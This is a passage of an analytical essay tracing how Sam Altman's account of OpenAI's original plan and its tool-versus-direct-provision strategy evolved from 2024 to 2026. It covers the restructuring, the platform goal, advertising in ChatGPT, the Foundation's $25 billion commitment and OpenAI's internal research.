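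The plan in the post is indirectly connected to safety. If benefits come from other people using OpenAI's models, every month of testing delays those benefits, and an executive who believes this will find it easier to agree to an early launch. That is a reason to worry about the plan, but not evidence that Altman was announcing a change in how OpenAI treated safety.

The post also came late as a signal that OpenAI's focus had changed. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in July 2019, it wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It said it would license some of its technology instead. Merchant quotes this passage and Mira Murati's April 2022 comment on the image generator DALL-E 2: "This is not a product." By that 2019 standard, OpenAI's focus had changed by early 2023, when it began selling ChatGPT subscriptions,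 over a year before Altman wrote "We are a business".

Merchant concluded that OpenAI had become "nearly the precise inverse of what it initially promised to be". He is right about openness, but he goes too far in calling the company "explicitly for-profit". In December 2024 a nonprofit still controlled it, though a subsidiary valued at $157 billion is unusual for a nonprofit. Merchant bases his charge on the company's record since 2015, which is much better evidence than a launch-day post.

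Robison was right that Altman had acknowledged a change. Critics were also right that OpenAI was becoming a product company, but that doesn't depend on whether Altman had acknowledged a change. Altman later accepted the description, writing with Pachocki in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that OpenAI had become a product company in its second phase.

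## What Altman and OpenAI said and did next, 2025 to 2026

Altman repeated the argument of his GPT-4o post many times over the next two and a half years. In 2024 it was a remark about how things seemed to be turning out, but by 2026 he was using it to argue that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and that the world would be safer if everyone had AI.

### The May 2025 letter

On 5 May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI (2025) announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the business. With the announcement, it published a letter from Altman to employees explaining how the company's plans had changed.

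Altman wrote that OpenAI had started without "a detailed sense" of how it would accomplish its mission, and that the founders "did not contemplate products". They sat around a kitchen table wondering what research to do, and did not really know how anyone would build AGI or use it. This account fits Altman's other recollections but is hard to reconcile with the definite "initial conception" in his post a year earlier. The difference may be due to the post's length, because a contrast drawn in two sentences needs a clear starting point.

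In the letter, Altman described something like an old plan but attributed it to other people. He wrote that many could imagine an oracle that told scientists and presidents what to do, and that many around OpenAI thought only a trusted few should have AI. He did not say whether he had been one of them, though his 2015 plan for a committee of five had at least come close to that view.

Altman now committed to making AGI available to everyone as "the most capable tool in human history". The 2024 post had left open whether access would extend beyond models like GPT-4o to AGI itself. He argued for universal access, saying that he trusted humanity and expected the good uses to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude", but he didn't argue that AGI would remain a tool.

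Altman also wrote in the letter that people wanted far more AI than OpenAI could supply. He thought serving all of humanity would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually cost trillions, so he wanted to replace the capped-profit arrangement with ordinary shares. A lab that kept its AI for its own use would also need a lot of computing power, but it would not have to answer questions from a large part of the world every day.

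### The livestream and the platform goal

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. Altman returned to the early plan in a livestream that day, where OpenAI also set out its research goals (OpenAI, 2025). He said "we" once thought AGI would be an "oracular thing in the sky" that would make wonderful things for people, but now OpenAI wanted to create tools and have people use them to create the future. He had used almost the same image on the All-In podcast just before the GPT-4o launch.

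| Altman's account | Who held the early view | How the benefits would arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post, May 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI would use its AI to create them |
| Letter, May 2025 | "A lot of people", some of them around OpenAI | An oracle would advise scientists and presidents |
| Livestream, October 2025 | "We" | The AI would make them |

In every version of Altman's story, ordinary people receive the benefits without having made them. The other details vary too much to treat any one version as a precise record of what the founders believed.

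Altman also said that OpenAI had concentrated on an assistant inside ChatGPT and would now become a platform for other people to build on. He used a test he attributed to Bill Gates, under which a company has built a platform when the people building on it create more value than the company does. He hoped OpenAI would meet that test in about a year.

The "other people" here are mostly companies and developers, as Robison had supposed in 2024. A year later, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), Altman told John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, about watching an 8- or 10-year-old make a complete video game. In Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026), he was enthusiastic about would-be entrepreneurs who have an idea but no technical skill. Once a model can write the software, the difference between a ChatGPT user and a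 developer starts to disappear. A child's game is still far from something "we all benefit from", but some of these people will presumably start real businesses.

### Access as a defence against concentrated power

In *Our principles* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 April, Altman described two possible futures. Either a handful of companies would use and control superintelligence (AI much more capable than people), or people would hold power in a decentralised way. He thought the second was much better, so OpenAI's goal was to put truly general AI in as many hands as possible.

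The first future looks a lot like direct provision by several companies. In 2024 Altman described direct provision as a plan OpenAI had outgrown, and now he was describing something close to it as a danger. He has a point, because if only a few companies could use superintelligence, everyone else would depend on their goodwill, however generous those companies were.

But OpenAI trains the model, sets the price and the rules, and can withdraw the service, so a billion people could use ChatGPT while one company kept most of the power over it. Altman partly granted this. He wrote that access was not enough and that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes, though he didn't name any. He also allowed that OpenAI might sometimes have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", meaning society's ability to cope with the harms of AI. One harm he mentioned was a model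 that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. That example is a problem for his 2025 argument about good and bad uses, because one engineered pandemic could outweigh a very large number of good uses.

The principles are also looser than the 2018 Charter. In the Charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. Altman made no such promise in 2026. He expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI developers on serious safety problems before going further, but he didn't say who would decide that one had begun. He promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles changed, but didn't mention the Charter.

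The looser version has some merit. Altman had written in the 2025 letter that there were now many great AGI companies, and a promise to stop competing with one of them is harder to apply when several others would carry on. If that was his reason, he didn't say so, though he could have.

OpenAI says its mission hasn't changed, and Altman restated it in the principles in its usual words. The wording is the same, but that doesn't answer a complaint about the commitments that went with it. A court might have examined that complaint in Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the founding mission. But on 18 May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026). The jury therefore didn't decide whether the mission had changed.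 Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

In June Altman and Pachocki wrote that OpenAI wanted to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", and that a key long-term role for people would be "deciding what is worth doing". This role differs slightly from the one in the 2024 post, where people were going to create things with AI, because by 2026 the AI might do most of the creating while people chose the goals. The change is natural as models improve, but it makes "tool" a rather less accurate word for the AI.

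Altman returned to the subject of concentrated power that August in an interview with the podcaster David Senra. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He worried that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI and nobody else would have a say. He also worried about AI escaping human control, but thought that people frightened of this might give up too much liberty for safety and so bring about the concentration he feared.

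SiliconANGLE took this as a thinly veiled reference to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. If so, the argument served Altman's interests, though it could still be right. But he had written in April that OpenAI might have to limit what people could do for the sake of resilience. He therefore agrees with more cautious people that some liberty may have to be given up, and disagrees with them about how much and when.

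Altman admitted in the same interview that he had been wrong to expect much more disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, because businesses take a long time to change their software, budgets and compliance processes. One drawback of providing tools, which he had left out of the 2024 post, is that the benefits arrive only as fast as other people can create them. Altman thought the delay was good on the whole because it would make the transition smoother.

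### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman's 2024 boast that ChatGPT came "without ads" was true for less than two years. The first ads appeared on 9 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI showed them to logged-in adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans had no ads, nor did the business and education plans. Free users could turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

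The advertising business grew quickly. By the end of August its annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 21 October OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that ads were available in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. ChatGPT then had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. The Plus and Pro plans still had no ads that month, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

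OpenAI had said in January that it pursued advertising only to support its mission and make AI more accessible. The argument is reasonable, since serving a billion people costs a great deal. OpenAI also lets free users choose between ads and fewer messages, which shows fairly openly what the ads pay for. Altman's 2024 plan was for paying customers to fund the free service, and advertisers are now among those customers. Go subscribers are in a stranger position because they pay and still see ads.

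John Battelle, a journalist who has long written about the search business, was less impressed. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) thought the ads looked harmless enough, but called the launch almost exactly the "playbook" of Google and Facebook, which both started with simple ads and then built much more sophisticated ones. OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users, and he thought this left a very large hole in its pledges.

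He was right about the direction. By August most campaigns used bidding based on clicks or results, and advertisers could target custom audiences. In October OpenAI introduced ads with pictures, which were to appear first while people were generating images. None of this breaks the main pledges that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see people's chats. But the pledges will be harder to keep if advertising becomes a large part of OpenAI's income. The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reported that advertising was no longer an afterthought.

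### OpenAI's own products

Ads also give OpenAI a reason to keep people in ChatGPT. If someone plans a holiday in another company's app built on the API, OpenAI earns a fee for the use of its model but cannot show that person a hotel ad. This incentive conflicts with the platform goal, under which OpenAI should want the other company's app to succeed.

OpenAI has always meant both to build its own products and to provide a platform for other developers. In the October 2025 livestream, Altman listed ChatGPT, the video app Sora and the Atlas browser, and said that devices and more apps were coming, but that he was most excited about what others would build. That month, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, the interviewer suggested that OpenAI was trying to become the "Windows of AI". The comparison is apt, and it should worry developers, because Microsoft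 ran the platform on which other companies sold their software and also sold Office, which competed with some of them.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI has passed Gates's test. In August 2026 OpenAI named its lines of business as advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and the API, without saying how much each brought in. The leaked projections that Kantrowitz reported in 2025 had ChatGPT ahead in revenue for years to come. Even a full breakdown of revenue wouldn't be enough, because it would leave out how much developers' products are worth to their customers. If ChatGPT earned OpenAI $4 billion, and developers paid it $1 billion for the API and made products worth $10 billion to their customers, OpenAI could still pass the test even though most of its revenue came from its own app.

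Open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run independently, are better evidence of a commitment to other people's work. Altman wrote in the May 2025 letter that OpenAI wanted to open-source very capable models, and the company released two open-weight models that year, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. As of August 2026, though, OpenAI's most powerful models were still closed.

### The Foundation's $25 billion

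The restructuring of October 2025 gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a stake in the business worth about $130 billion. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

This is much closer to direct provision than anything in the 2024 post. OpenAI's nonprofit chooses the problem, pays for the work and can give away the results. The health programme was to start with open datasets and funding for scientists, so people outside OpenAI will do a lot of the research. But they will do it because the Foundation decided it mattered, not because a customer wanted it. That could help with diseases that are unprofitable to treat.

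The Foundation's money depends on OpenAI's tools, however, because its wealth is mostly shares, which, as Taylor pointed out, will be worth more if OpenAI succeeds as a company. An initial stake of about 26 percent replaced its old claim on profits above the investors' caps, and it may get more shares if the company does very well. If OpenAI became as valuable as its founders once imagined, the old arrangement could have left far more for the nonprofit to distribute. The new one gives it a large fortune before AGI arrives, which is an advantage if those profits never come.

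### Research that OpenAI does itself

OpenAI has also continued to use its own AI to make discoveries. In the October 2025 livestream, Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said that faster scientific discovery would perhaps be the most significant long-term effect of AI. He thought it would be worth using entire data centres on problems that really matter, which very few of the "other people" in Altman's post could do.

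In autumn 2026 OpenAI used unreleased internal models to produce new results in mathematics. This is an almost pure case of direct provision, in which OpenAI uses its AI to create benefits itself. Cheeky Pint's introduction to the October interview with Altman mentions internal experiments on problems such as Navier-Stokes, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow.

Mathematics is an unusually easy case, because a published proof costs almost nothing to copy and needs no clinical trial. OpenAI would find it much harder to deliver a medicine this way. Mathematicians can also do a great deal with the models OpenAI sells, so the company's own research doesn't stop others from creating things.

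How long OpenAI keeps its strongest models to itself matters more. If it releases each one within a few months, it has only a head start, and there are good safety reasons to test a model before giving it to a billion people. But Altman and Pachocki also plan to build an automated AI researcher, which would be most useful to OpenAI for making its next model. The company would then have a strong reason to use its best AI privately and give everyone else a less capable "personal AGI".
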